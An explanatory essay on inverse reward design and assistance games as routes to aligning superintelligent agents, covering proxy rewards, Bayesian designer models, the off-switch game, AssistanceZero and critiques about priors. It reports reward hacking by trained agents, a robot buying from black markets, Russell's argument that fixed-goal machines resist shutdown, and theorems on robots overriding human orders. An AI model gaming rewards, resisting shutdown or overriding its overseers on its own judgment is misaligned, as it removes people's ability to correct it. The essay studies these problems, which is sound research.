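# Whether Bayesian reward inference can align agents far smarter than their designers

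## Reading a written reward as evidence

Bayesian reward inference is a family of methods for giving goals to artificial agents. The agent treats the goal its designers wrote down as evidence about what they wanted, and uses probability theory to work out what else they might have meant. The method at the centre of the debate is inverse reward design (IRD), which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues introduced in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017).

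The question is whether inference of this sort can keep an agent working towards what its designers want when it is far smarter than they are. "Far smarter" here means more capable than humans across virtually all domains, which is how Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) define superintelligence in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Such an agent predicts and plans better than its designers almost everywhere, but it has to learn from them what they want.

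### What a reward function is and how it goes wrong

A reward function assigns a number to each situation an agent can get into, with higher numbers for better situations. In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a program tries out actions and gradually learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. The field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, describes the reward as "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved".

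People seldom get a reward function right on the first attempt. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had reached their latest reward function by trial and error, writing a reward, training the agent, watching what it did and then adjusting the reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same practice in research on self-driving cars. Researchers behind eight publications described how they had designed their rewards, and in all eight cases they had written a weighted sum of measured quantities and then adjusted it by hand until the car drove acceptably.

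A designer who follows this procedure corrects only the faults she sees. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that books flights. Its designer likes cheap flights, but she would pay $5 extra to avoid a layover and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward counts only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a layover although a direct one costs $7. She adds a penalty of 5 for each layover, the program picks the direct flight, and she considers the job done. The program never chose an overnight flight while she was watching, so she doesn't notice that her reward ignores them, and the program books one the next time it runs.

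The function she wrote is a proxy reward. Her true reward is the function that would score every flight the way she wants, and the program never receives it.

Booth and colleagues found people making the same kind of mistake. They asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards led to the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did. One participant had given a small bonus for being hungry but not thirsty. This did no harm when the food was near the water, but when it was far away, the best plan under that reward was to stay hungry and keep collecting the bonus. The program drew a new layout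 for each training run, so some participants may never have seen the hard ones. A one-hour session on a toy grid is also a poor guide to how often professional projects fail. Still, Booth and colleagues take the result as support for the premise of IRD, that a written reward is an observation about the goal and an imperfect statement of it.

Language models can now write rewards. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), these typically far surpass human-written ones, but a high score still does not guarantee the intended behaviour. Two of its authors watched and rated simulated humanoid robots that were supposed to walk or crawl. Of 67 trained controllers, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's built-in reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted robots earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

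These gaps are more dangerous in a more capable agent, because it can reach more situations that nobody tested. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagines a coffee-making robot whose owner scores drinks mainly by taste, cost and caffeine, and tests the scoring only on legal purchases. A resourceful robot then finds black-market bean producers and buys from them, because the score doesn't penalize this. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, a fixed reward that judges only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour remains safe. The designer would have to supply a prohibitive amount of information to write a safe reward of that kind.

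### From the proxy back to the goal

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. It starts from a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence. The rule multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis were true, and then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior.

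*Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) defines inverse reinforcement learning as an attempt to find a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. IRD has the same aim, but its evidence is a reward function that a person wrote.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain the method with a story. Alice, an engineer, is building a robot that should reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She writes a reward with lawns and dirt paths in mind, checks that the robot behaves well, and deploys it. The robot then comes across lava. Her reward doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that maximises the reward literally may drive straight in, although Alice would have penalised lava if she had thought of it. In one version of the story, the lava confuses the robot's terrain classifier and receives an arbitrary score. In a simpler version, which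 makes the formulas easier to follow, the robot has a working lava detector whose reading Alice never had a reason to consider.

The first ingredient is the training environment, the situations for which Alice wrote her reward. Formally, it is a Markov decision process without a reward: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a number of steps. Alice's training environment contains grass, dirt and a target, but no lava.

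A feature is a measured property of a situation, such as the type of terrain underfoot. For any route the robot might take, φ is the list of feature totals along the way, and w is a list of weights, one for each feature. The reward of the route is w·φ, the sum of the totals after each is multiplied by its weight. Suppose each step subtracts 1, each grass cell subtracts a further 2, and reaching the target adds 20. A route that reaches the target in eight steps, three of them on grass, then scores 20 − 8 − 6 = 6. The robot's reward space is the set of weight lists it considers as candidates for the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes such linear rewards as a common simplification that keeps the inference tractable and explainable. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, most rewards that language models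 write as code are also weighted sums.

Everything else depends on the assumption that Alice is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that it produces truly good behaviour in the training environment. The assumption doesn't cover any other environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car whose designers wrote its reward for clear weather. Their reward is good evidence of how they want the car to drive on a clear day, but it may generalise badly to other conditions. IRD interprets a proxy by comparing it with the other proxies Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that people interpret speech in a similar way. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

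To turn the assumption into a formula, write v for the weights in Alice's proxy and w for the weights in a candidate true reward. Write φ(v) for the average feature totals of the routes that the robot takes in the training environment when it works from v. The designer model is then

P(v | w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ(v))

The left-hand side is the probability that a designer whose true reward is w would write the proxy v. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". On the right, w·φ(v) is the value, measured by the true reward, of what the robot does when it follows the proxy. The exponential function, exp, turns that value into a positive number, and each extra unit of value multiplies the odds of a proxy by the same factor.

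The parameter β sets how reliable the designer is. At β = 0 she is equally likely to write any proxy, so her choice carries no information. As β grows, she becomes nearly certain to write a proxy that produces the best behaviour available in training. Computing φ(v) also requires an assumption about how the robot responds to a proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice expects a nearly optimal robot, which takes each route with probability proportional to the exponential of the route's score under the proxy.

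Bayes' rule reverses the designer model and gives the posterior over true rewards:

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the prior and Z(w) is the normalising constant, the sum of exp(β × w·φ(v′)) over every proxy v′ the designer might have written, or the integral if the proxies form a continuous range. Dividing by Z(w) turns "proportional to" into a probability, and the inference goes badly wrong without it. For example, a candidate reward that gives every route a bonus of 100 would score Alice's training behaviour very highly, but it would score all other behaviour just as highly, and the division cancels the bonus. A candidate gains from the evidence only if it scores the behaviour Alice's proxy produced above the behaviour other proxies would have produced.

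Z(w) also takes the most computation, because each term in the sum requires solving a planning problem, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. One method sums over a random sample of proxies instead of all of them. Another works out how the robot would behave in training under Alice's proxy, treats that behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them. In this second method, trusting Alice more means treating the behaviour as a larger number of demonstrations.

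A small example with made-up numbers illustrates the rule. Suppose Alice could write only two proxy rewards. One penalizes crossing grass, so the robot takes the dirt path around the lawn. The other ignores grass, so the robot goes straight across. Suppose also that there are two candidate true rewards, each with a prior probability of 50%. Under the first, Alice wants the robot to stay off the grass, and the dirt route is worth 2 to her and the lawn route 0. Under the second, she cares only about speed, and the lawn route is worth 2 and the dirt route 1.

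Alice writes the proxy that penalizes grass. With β at 1, if she minds the grass, she would do this with probability e² / (e² + 1), about 0.88. If she cares only about speed, she would do it with probability e / (e + e²), about 0.27. The posterior probability that she minds the grass therefore rises from 50% to about 77%. With β at 5 it would rise above 99%, and with β at 0 it would stay at 50%. The three results differ only because they assume different values of β, the designer's reliability.

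To add lava to the example, we split each candidate into two versions, one that gives lava a weight of −10 and one that gives it 0. No route in the training environment crosses lava, so the lava total in φ(v) is zero whichever proxy Alice writes. The lava weight is multiplied by that zero in the exponential and in every term of Z(w), so it affects neither. The two versions of each candidate therefore have the same likelihood, and the evidence doesn't change the prior odds between them.

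Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the principle more broadly: rewards that would produce similar behaviour in training should count as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote down. Their formula gives two candidates exactly equal likelihoods when they differ by the same amount on every training route, because the difference then cancels against Z(w). Lava is the simplest case, with a difference of zero. In other cases the principle holds only approximately. For example, doubling every weight in w leaves the best route unchanged but has the same effect on the likelihood as doubling β.

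### What people supply before the inference starts

The proxy alone is not enough to run any of this. Someone also has to provide four other things:

- A prior over the candidate rewards. In the lava case it alone decides how probable it is that Alice minds lava.
- The features and the reward space. Mindermann and colleagues allow for features that people code by hand or that another method learns. They also let the space of true rewards differ from the space of proxies, so that a designer can write simple rewards while the agent considers more complicated ones. Either way, the inference can only spread probability over candidates that somebody has put in the space.
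- The designer model, including a value for β. This takes in the list of proxies the designer might have written and the account of how she expects the robot to respond to them.
- The assumed training environment, which Hadfield-Menell later called the development environment. The designer's burden is lighter than usual, since her reward has to work in only one setting, but the agent needs a correct description of that setting.

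An error in any of these is a misspecification, and even a small one can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the robot's description of the training environment wrongly included a pool of lava on the shortest route to the target. Alice's proxy puts no penalty on lava, so a robot optimizing it there would have gone straight across. Under the same formula, her choice of proxy would then be evidence that she does not mind the robot crossing lava.

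## The case for agents that are uncertain about their goal

Proponents of reward inference accept that its assumptions can be wrong, but they defend it because they think the usual alternative, a capable agent with a fixed goal, is far more dangerous. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the paper that introduced IRD, has argued this since at least 2016. He and his Berkeley colleagues have produced most of the theorems and experiments that support the case.

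In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. He considers this a mistake because people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly once a machine is used outside the laboratory. He compares the problem to stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third is always to undo the first two.

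A wrong objective does limited damage while machines are weak, because people can reset the machine and try again. Russell warns in the Science Focus article *How to make AI that works, for us* that people will probably lose this option once the machine is more capable than its designers. A machine with almost any fixed goal will do worse at that goal if somebody switches it off. In Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The machine therefore has a reason to stop people from interfering, even if it has no survival instinct and even when they are interfering because the goal is wrong.

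Russell proposes to build machines on three principles instead. He gave an early version of them in Scientific American in 2016:

- The machine's purpose is to realise human values as far as possible. It has no other aims, and nobody builds in a drive for self-preservation.
- The machine starts out uncertain about what those values are.
- It learns about them by observing the choices that people make.

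In *If We Succeed*, Russell counts nearly everything people do as evidence of what they want. This evidence includes commands, requests, inaction, the things people make and the institutions they live under. IRD uses just one kind, a written reward.

The uncertainty makes no difference unless the machine can learn more about its goal. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 50% chance that a vase is worth 10 to its owner and a 50% chance that it is worth nothing. If the robot can never find out more, its best plan is to treat the vase as worth 5, exactly as a robot with a fixed goal might. If it can ask the owner, it does better to protect the vase if the answer is 10 and ignore it if the answer is nothing. Russell therefore considers the main difference between the two models to be the information about preferences that the machine receives while it is running.

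### The assistance game

An assistance game is the mathematical form of this proposal. A human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, give a full definition. The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player and a set of possible reward parameters, θ, which play the same role as the weights w in IRD. It begins by drawing a starting state and a value of θ from a known probability distribution. At each step t, the human takes an action h and the assistant takes an action a, both receive the reward R(s, h, a; θ), and the environment moves to a new state s. The human's choices can depend on θ. The assistant's choices can depend only on what it has seen so far. Together they try to maximise

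J = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) × R(s, h, a; θ) ]

E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The sum Σ runs over all the steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The assistant's prior is the distribution that θ is drawn from.

Researchers first studied the simplest assistance game under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Hadfield-Menell described inverse reward design (IRD) as another assistance game, in which the human writes the proxy reward and the robot then has to act on it.

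He also explained how such a game differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that watched a person's morning routine, inferred the reward behind it and adopted that reward as its own would wash its face and try to drink coffee. In an assistance game, the robot would instead have coffee ready for the person while she washed. The person also behaves differently in the game, because she knows the robot is watching and can act in ways that teach it what she wants. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes she acts as if nobody were learning from her.

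### Why an uncertain agent would wait for approval

The best-known result about assistance games concerns shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot with an action in mind and three choices. It can act at once, bypassing human oversight. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell the human what it would like to do and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

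Let U be the value of the proposed action to the human, and let switching the robot off have value 0. The robot doesn't know U but has a probability distribution over it. Suppose it believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and that the human can tell which value is correct.

| Robot's choice | Action is good (80%) | Action is harmful (20%) | Expected value |
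|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is worth twice as much as acting, because the human stops the robot in exactly the cases where the action would do harm.

The general argument is just as short. A human who judges correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. In symbols, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without her, the robot has to make one choice for all cases, and the best it can get is max(E[U], 0). Whatever value U takes, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages, so

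E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The two sides are equal only if the robot is sure that the action isn't harmful, or sure that it isn't beneficial. In every other case the robot strictly prefers to wait, even if it is very confident. If the action had a 99% chance of being worth +10 and a 1% chance of being worth −20, acting would be worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9.

The robot defers because the human's decision carries information about U. If lightning controlled the off switch and let the action go ahead 80% of the time, whatever its value, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 in the first example, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to the standard result in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The theorem depends on the human's judgement, and the robot's incentive to defer can disappear if she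 makes mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that it can also disappear when she is perfectly rational, if she and the robot each see only part of the situation.

Too much uncertainty can make a robot less useful. The same team simulated a designer who sells robots to customers with different preferences, where each robot gets a noisy reading of what its own customer wants. Extra uncertainty strengthened a robot's incentive to wait, but the robots were most useful when their uncertainty matched what Bayes' rule would give them from the correct prior. Beyond that point they became less useful, and the loss was steeper when a robot had more actions to choose from. Proponents therefore want the uncertainty to come from the evidence, since an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

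### When an agent should disobey

Waiting for approval is different from following every order. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when the car is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, use this example to introduce a theorem about when disobedience is beneficial.

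In their model, the human orders the robot to take an action in each round. The robot treats the order as evidence about her true reward, which is a weighted sum of features as in IRD, and then chooses its own action. The human makes mistakes, but the better an action is, the more likely she is to order it. The theorem compares a robot that always obeys with one that applies Bayes' rule to all the orders so far and takes the action with the highest expected reward. If the second robot's model of the human is correct, its expected reward in every round is at least as high as the obedient robot's.

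The proof is that the ordered action is always one of the inferring robot's options, and the robot chooses another only when that one has a higher expected reward under the posterior. Milli and colleagues also prove that the two robots behave identically if and only if the human is perfectly rational. Every order from a perfectly rational human is the best action under every reward that remains possible, so the inferring robot has no reason to do anything else.

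A robot can outperform the person who instructs it by using many of her orders to infer what she is trying to achieve, even though she may get any single order wrong. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the inferring robot's advantage over a robot that always obeyed grew with the number of orders, and its obedience fell until it followed only the optimal orders. It learned more slowly from humans who made more errors, but its eventual advantage was larger because it had more mistakes to correct.

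All of this requires the robot to have the right model. Milli and colleagues think it is "almost certain" that a robot's models of human preferences and behaviour will be wrong. In their experiments, they found that a robot whose model lacks some relevant features can do worse than an obedient one. They recommend that robots err on the side of obedience until the models improve.

### The lava experiment

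An agent that meets a new hazard may have nobody to ask. In the main test of IRD, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this case with Alice's robot on a grid of grass, dirt, lava and target cells. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

The team compared two agents. The literal agent planned its route to maximise the proxy reward. The inferring agent computed a posterior over true rewards, then used risk-averse planning, choosing the route that did best under the worst plausible reward. It needed this second step because an agent that can't learn more and maximises its average reward ignores its own uncertainty, as with the vase. The team measured the share of runs in which each agent entered a lava cell.

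In the simplest version, the robot had a detector for every type of terrain, including lava, and the inferring agent entered lava less often than the literal one. In another version, the robot had two sensors that gave matching readings for every cell in training. On the test map, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. A robot that relied on the second sensor would head for the lava. The inferring agent had no evidence for trusting one sensor over the other, so it went to a target that both sensors identified.

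The hardest version is more realistic because the robot had no direct indicator of lava. It observed each cell as 50 numbers, drawn at random from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The simulated designer wanted to give 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, but did not consider that lava might exist. In one condition, the team took 1,000 samples of the three familiar terrains and fitted a linear formula that predicted the score from the 50 numbers. Many other formulas would have led to the same behaviour in training while giving lava very different scores, so the cautious planner avoided lava. The results largely matched the simpler versions.

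In the other condition, a classifier first labelled each cell as grass, dirt or target, and the reward depended on the label. All the methods did considerably worse. The classifier had to give every lava cell one of the three familiar labels, and there was a fair chance of it labelling at least one as the target. The inference was also harder, since the labels are not a linear function of the measurements. This condition is the closest to Alice's original story, in which lava confuses the robot's terrain classifier.

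The experiment shows that an agent can avoid a hazard that its designer forgot, even when none of its features represents that hazard. However, the test used a small grid and involved no human designers. The team had also first compared several planning methods on the simpler versions and kept the one that worked best.

### From toy grids to Minecraft

For years, researchers solved only very small assistance games, with about ten possible rewards or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a much larger one in a version of the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. The building area measures 11 by 10 by 10 cells, and each cell is empty or holds one of nine types of block, so there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Both players gain a point when either places or removes a block correctly, and lose one when either makes a mistake.

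No program can apply Bayes' rule to 10^400 goals one at a time, so the AssistanceZero algorithm trains a neural network to estimate the posterior. The network uses the game so far to predict which type of block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level, then uses these predictions to simulate possible continuations and choose an action.

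Separating prediction from action helped. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that has to learn both at once from the reward. The best assistant trained this way built about 7% of the house. The AssistanceZero assistant built 27%, and the simulated person it was helping needed 158 building actions instead of the 200 she needed alone.

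The simulated person is crucial to the method because the assistant learns what human actions mean by playing with her. The team recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared eight ways of modelling them. The two models that assumed people act nearly optimally were the worst at predicting what real people did and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation of the recordings with some planning. One of these assistants built 26% of the house and reduced the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built 3% and reduced the person's actions only to 241.

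Sixteen people then built houses with each assistant. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 on average for helpfulness on a five-point scale, the imitating assistant 1.7 and an expert human helper 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. It impressed participants by removing other misplaced blocks itself after they broke one or two. Proponents predict this kind of behaviour from an agent that treats a correction as evidence about the goal.

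Laidlaw and colleagues made the problem much larger, but they kept several convenient assumptions. The model of the person stayed fixed while the assistant trained. The training and test houses were different, but they came from the same collection, so the assistant's prior was close to correct by construction. The training process also used the true plan of every house to correct the network's guesses, but designers who want to teach an agent what people value have no correct answers to train it on.

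### Guarantees for learning to assist

AssistanceZero comes with no proof that its assistant will play well. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee for a simpler game, repeated for T rounds. In each round the human has one of a finite list of preferences, which may change from round to round. She sees her preference and takes an action. The assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1.

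The human and the assistant have to develop a shared language while they play, because her actions both earn reward and signal what she wants. A policy for the human assigns an action to each preference, and a policy for the assistant assigns a response to each human action. Even with ten preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10^20 pairs of policies, too many to try. The proof shows that the problem has diminishing returns. Each additional pairing of a human action with a response gives the human another way to get what she wants, but it adds less when she already has many. Efficient methods can find approximate solutions to problems with this structure without trying every pair.

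The paper measures success by regret, which compares what the players earned with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. Over T rounds, the algorithms guarantee about 63% of that best total (exactly 1 − 1/e), minus a shortfall that grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4). Since this is slower than T, the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. After 10,000 rounds it is about 0.1 per round, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing changes of policy, the shortfall grows roughly as the square root of T, which lowers that figure to 0.01. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction larger than 1 − 1/e unless RP equals NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

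These are the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, but they rest on assumptions that would be hard to meet with a superhuman agent. The human, like the assistant, has to follow a prescribed learning algorithm. Her sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so the assistant can't change what she wants, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning without this restriction. Most importantly, the assistant sees the true reward after every round, whereas an IRD agent never sees it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open how to extend the results to long interactions in which the human has one lasting preference.

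### Why greater intelligence might help

An agent with a fixed wrong goal becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Proponents expect that an agent trying to work out what people want will become less dangerous instead, because a better reasoner can learn more from the same evidence. Russell writes in Science Focus that such a machine's actions become more beneficial as it understands human preferences better.

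His example is a game of chess. A machine that assumes people always play perfectly might watch someone lose and conclude that she wanted to, whereas one that understands how people think would recognise a blunder. Similarly, a weak reasoner might take the missing lava penalty in Alice's reward as a sign that she doesn't mind lava, but a stronger one could work out that engineers forget things, that lava destroys robots and that Alice doesn't want to lose hers. The stronger reasoner could also carry out the calculations that IRD currently has to approximate.

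Hadfield-Menell is more cautious about what the framework can do now. He told AXRP that assistance games are primarily an analytical tool, and that building current AI systems as solutions to them would not meaningfully reduce existential risk on its own. In his view, the inference methods available in 2021 couldn't track the kinds of uncertainty that a truly advanced system would need to. This criticism is compatible with the hope that more capable systems will make better inferences.

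Russell makes a much stronger claim in *If We Succeed*, that uncertainty about objectives is crucial to building systems "of arbitrary intelligence that are provably beneficial to humans". In a talk titled *AI* (2024), he described his aim as finding a mathematical problem whose solution people would be happy with, however well a machine solved it. He thinks assistance games are such a problem, and that this can be proved "under certain assumptions". One assumption he mentions in *If We Succeed* concerns the "support and bias" of the machine's prior. The support is the set of rewards to which the prior gives any probability. If the true reward is outside that set, Bayesian updating will never give it any probability, however intelligent the machine is.

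## The argument that the error moves up a level

Somebody has to choose the support of the machine's prior, and the commonest objection to reward inference starts there. Critics doubt that people who can't write a correct reward function can write correct assumptions for inferring one. Their argument has four steps:

1. People cannot write down the true reward for a highly capable agent.
2. People also write the prior, the reward space and the designer model.
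3. A capable agent pursues whatever goal these inputs and the evidence together imply.
4. A mistake in the inputs can therefore give the agent a wrong goal, and the original problem returns one level up.

A commenter in the online discussion *Is CIRL a promising agenda* quotes the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who calls specifying an update rule that converges to a good goal "just a reframing of the problem of specifying a desirable goal" and regards the uncertainty as a red herring. The person who opened the discussion wondered why a reframing couldn't still be a useful part of a solution.

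Proponents accept the first step, since it is their own reason for distrusting fixed rewards. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives this step some formal support. He models alignment as a group of agents, including humans, who have to reach approximate agreement on a list of objectives. Once the group or the list is large enough, the agents have to communicate a lot however much computing power they have, and Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. However, the proof covers alignment in general, so the same limit applies to an agent that infers values and a person who writes them down. The result therefore doesn't help to choose between the two.

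### How each input acts as a proxy

Where the evidence can't distinguish between possible rewards, whoever chooses the prior in effect chooses the reward. Suppose Alice never writes a lava penalty, but her robot starts with a 5% probability that lava has a weight of −10 and a 95% probability that it has a weight of 0. As with the vase, a robot that maximises its average reward acts as if the average were its goal, so it treats each lava cell as a loss of half a point. It will cross one lava cell to save one point elsewhere. With a prior of 20% instead of 5%, the average loss is 2 points and the robot goes around the lava.

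Risk-averse planning makes the robot less sensitive to such numbers, but it requires the designers to choose a baseline, because rewards have no natural zero against which to judge how badly a route might turn out. The choice of baseline can change the robot's decision even when its beliefs stay the same. Suppose two rewards are plausible. Under one, route A is 5 points better than route B, and under the other it is 1 point worse. If the designers score everything relative to B, A's worst case is −1 and B's is 0, so the robot takes B. If they score everything relative to A, B's worst case is −5 and A's is 0, so the robot takes A.

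Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and tried three reference points in their lava experiment: the starting state, the average feature totals from training, and a measure of how much reward the whole environment offers. The training average worked best. They suspect this was because the test maps closely resembled the training maps, and they expect the right reference point to vary with the situation.

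The reward space restricts what the robot can conclude. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that describes terrain by its red, green and blue colour values. Suppose grass is pure green, lava is pure red and the target is yellow. Yellow is an equal mixture of red and green, so in a weighted sum of the three colours its score is the red score plus the green score. Every candidate reward that penalises both grass and lava therefore penalises the target too. Alice's actual wishes are not in the space, though nobody meant to exclude them.

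Lawrence Chan, who studied assistance games at Berkeley, thinks this is the normal situation. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* (2026), Chan writes that the reward space "almost certainly does not contain the true preferences of the human".

### What a choice of beta does

The designer model contains the least visible of these choices. The effect of β is easiest to calculate in the approximation of IRD that treats Alice's proxy as β pretended demonstrations. The likelihood of a candidate reward w is then

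P(v | w) ∝ [exp(w·φ(v)) / Z₁(w)]^β

Here φ(v) means the same as before, and Z₁(w) is the sum of exp(w·φ) over all the routes the robot could have taken in training. The expression in square brackets is the likelihood of one demonstration, and raising it to the power β has the same effect as seeing that demonstration β times.

If two candidates have equal normalising constants and the first scores the training behaviour one unit higher than the second, the constants cancel and the evidence favours the first by e^β to 1. The last column of the table shows the robot's posterior if its prior favoured the second candidate by 100 to 1.

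| β | Odds from the evidence | Final odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 100 to 1 for the second |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 for the first | 37 to 1 for the second |
| 5 | 148 to 1 for the first | 1.5 to 1 for the first |
| 10 | 22,000 to 1 for the first | 220 to 1 for the first |

Alice wrote a single reward, which is the same in every row. The robot switches from near-certainty in one candidate to near-certainty in the other only because somebody typed in a different number for how reliable she is. If that person overrates her reliability, the robot treats an accident of her wording as overwhelming evidence about what she wants.

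Researchers have already had to replace one model of human behaviour because it was wrong. Chan recounts that the original work on inverse reinforcement learning assumed that people always choose the best available action. This was untenable, so the field moved to a model in which people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability. IRD applies the same idea to designers. The second model allows for mistakes, but people wrote it too, and few would defend it as an accurate account of how engineers make them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it "relatively simple" and say that it implicitly assumes, for example, that the errors are independent of one another.

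Designers could try to write down exactly how people fall short. Daniel Filan (2020) raises this option on his podcast, AXRP, while introducing an interview with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, and adds "except that we don't know that either". Shah had tried to have the agent learn people's systematic mistakes at the same time as their goals. Such an agent no longer needs a fixed value of β, but it needs a prior over the ways people make mistakes, and somebody has to write that prior too.

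### Hadfield-Menell's and Shah's versions

Hadfield-Menell has described a regress of this kind himself. In his 2021 interview on AXRP, Filan suggested that a human in an assistance game could simply type out her reward function and leave the rest to the robot. Hadfield-Menell replied that this depends on the human and the robot sharing a code. He imagined a person in a small maze who doesn't care where she goes, and so could describe her preferences in as much detail as she liked by using left and right moves as binary digits. But many codes would work, and a robot that decoded her message with a slightly different one might do the opposite of what she wanted. He called the problem of choosing the code a "preference specification specification problem", and it wasn't clear to him that he was much better off.

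He was talking about arbitrary codes, which he contrasted with ordinary demonstrations, where a person does roughly what she wants and the robot learns by watching. People's mistakes in demonstrations depend partly on how much is at stake, which in theory limits the damage. IRD falls between the two, because Alice's proxy is a message, but the robot interprets it through the behaviour the proxy produces in training, which she could have watched and corrected. The remark therefore counts against a designer model more when the model is merely a convention, and less when it describes something people reliably do.

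Critics also cite Shah, whose view, as reported by Ivan Vendrov, is that reward uncertainty hides the difficulty of alignment in choices such as the prior. Vendrov has defended reward uncertainty against a different objection. In the discussion of Stuart Armstrong's post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*, Shah argues more specifically that an assistance game has to commit to a particular link between rewards and behaviour, and that it fixes the reward for the length of an episode. In Shah's example, the prior can allow for a person who wants heroin without knowing it, and for another who doesn't want it, but not for one who doesn't want it at the start of an episode and does later. Shah accepts that this may happen in the real world, and that the agent's policy would then no longer be the best one.

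Armstrong explains in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* why such a link is unavoidable. An agent can check a belief about the weather against the weather, but preferences are not simply facts about the universe in this way. If someone orders Sichuan hot pot, the agent needs a rule for turning the order into a conclusion about what the person likes, which Armstrong calls a bridging assumption. In the comments on Armstrong's post, Shah agrees that designers are in trouble if the prior and the update rule (the link) together lead to bad behaviour. The distinction between the two matters for the replies to the regress argument, because evidence can often repair a bad prior, but the link determines what that evidence means.

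### Why a wrong prior may not matter

The argument has a gap between its second and fourth steps. People write both the reward and the inputs to the inference, but it doesn't follow that the two are equally hard to get right. Designers who can't specify a reward accurately enough may still be able to specify the inputs, if the inference tolerates larger errors in them. The critics need to show that the inputs tolerate no more error than the reward did.

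The argument often fails when only the prior is wrong. Suppose that a robot's prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against the true reward, and that each new observation is three times as probable under the true reward as under its rival. If the observations are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 3 each time. The odds first favour the true reward after seven observations, at about 2 to 1, and after fourteen they are nearly 4,800 to 1. If the prior odds were a million to 1 against, the robot would need only six more observations, thirteen in all, to favour the true reward.

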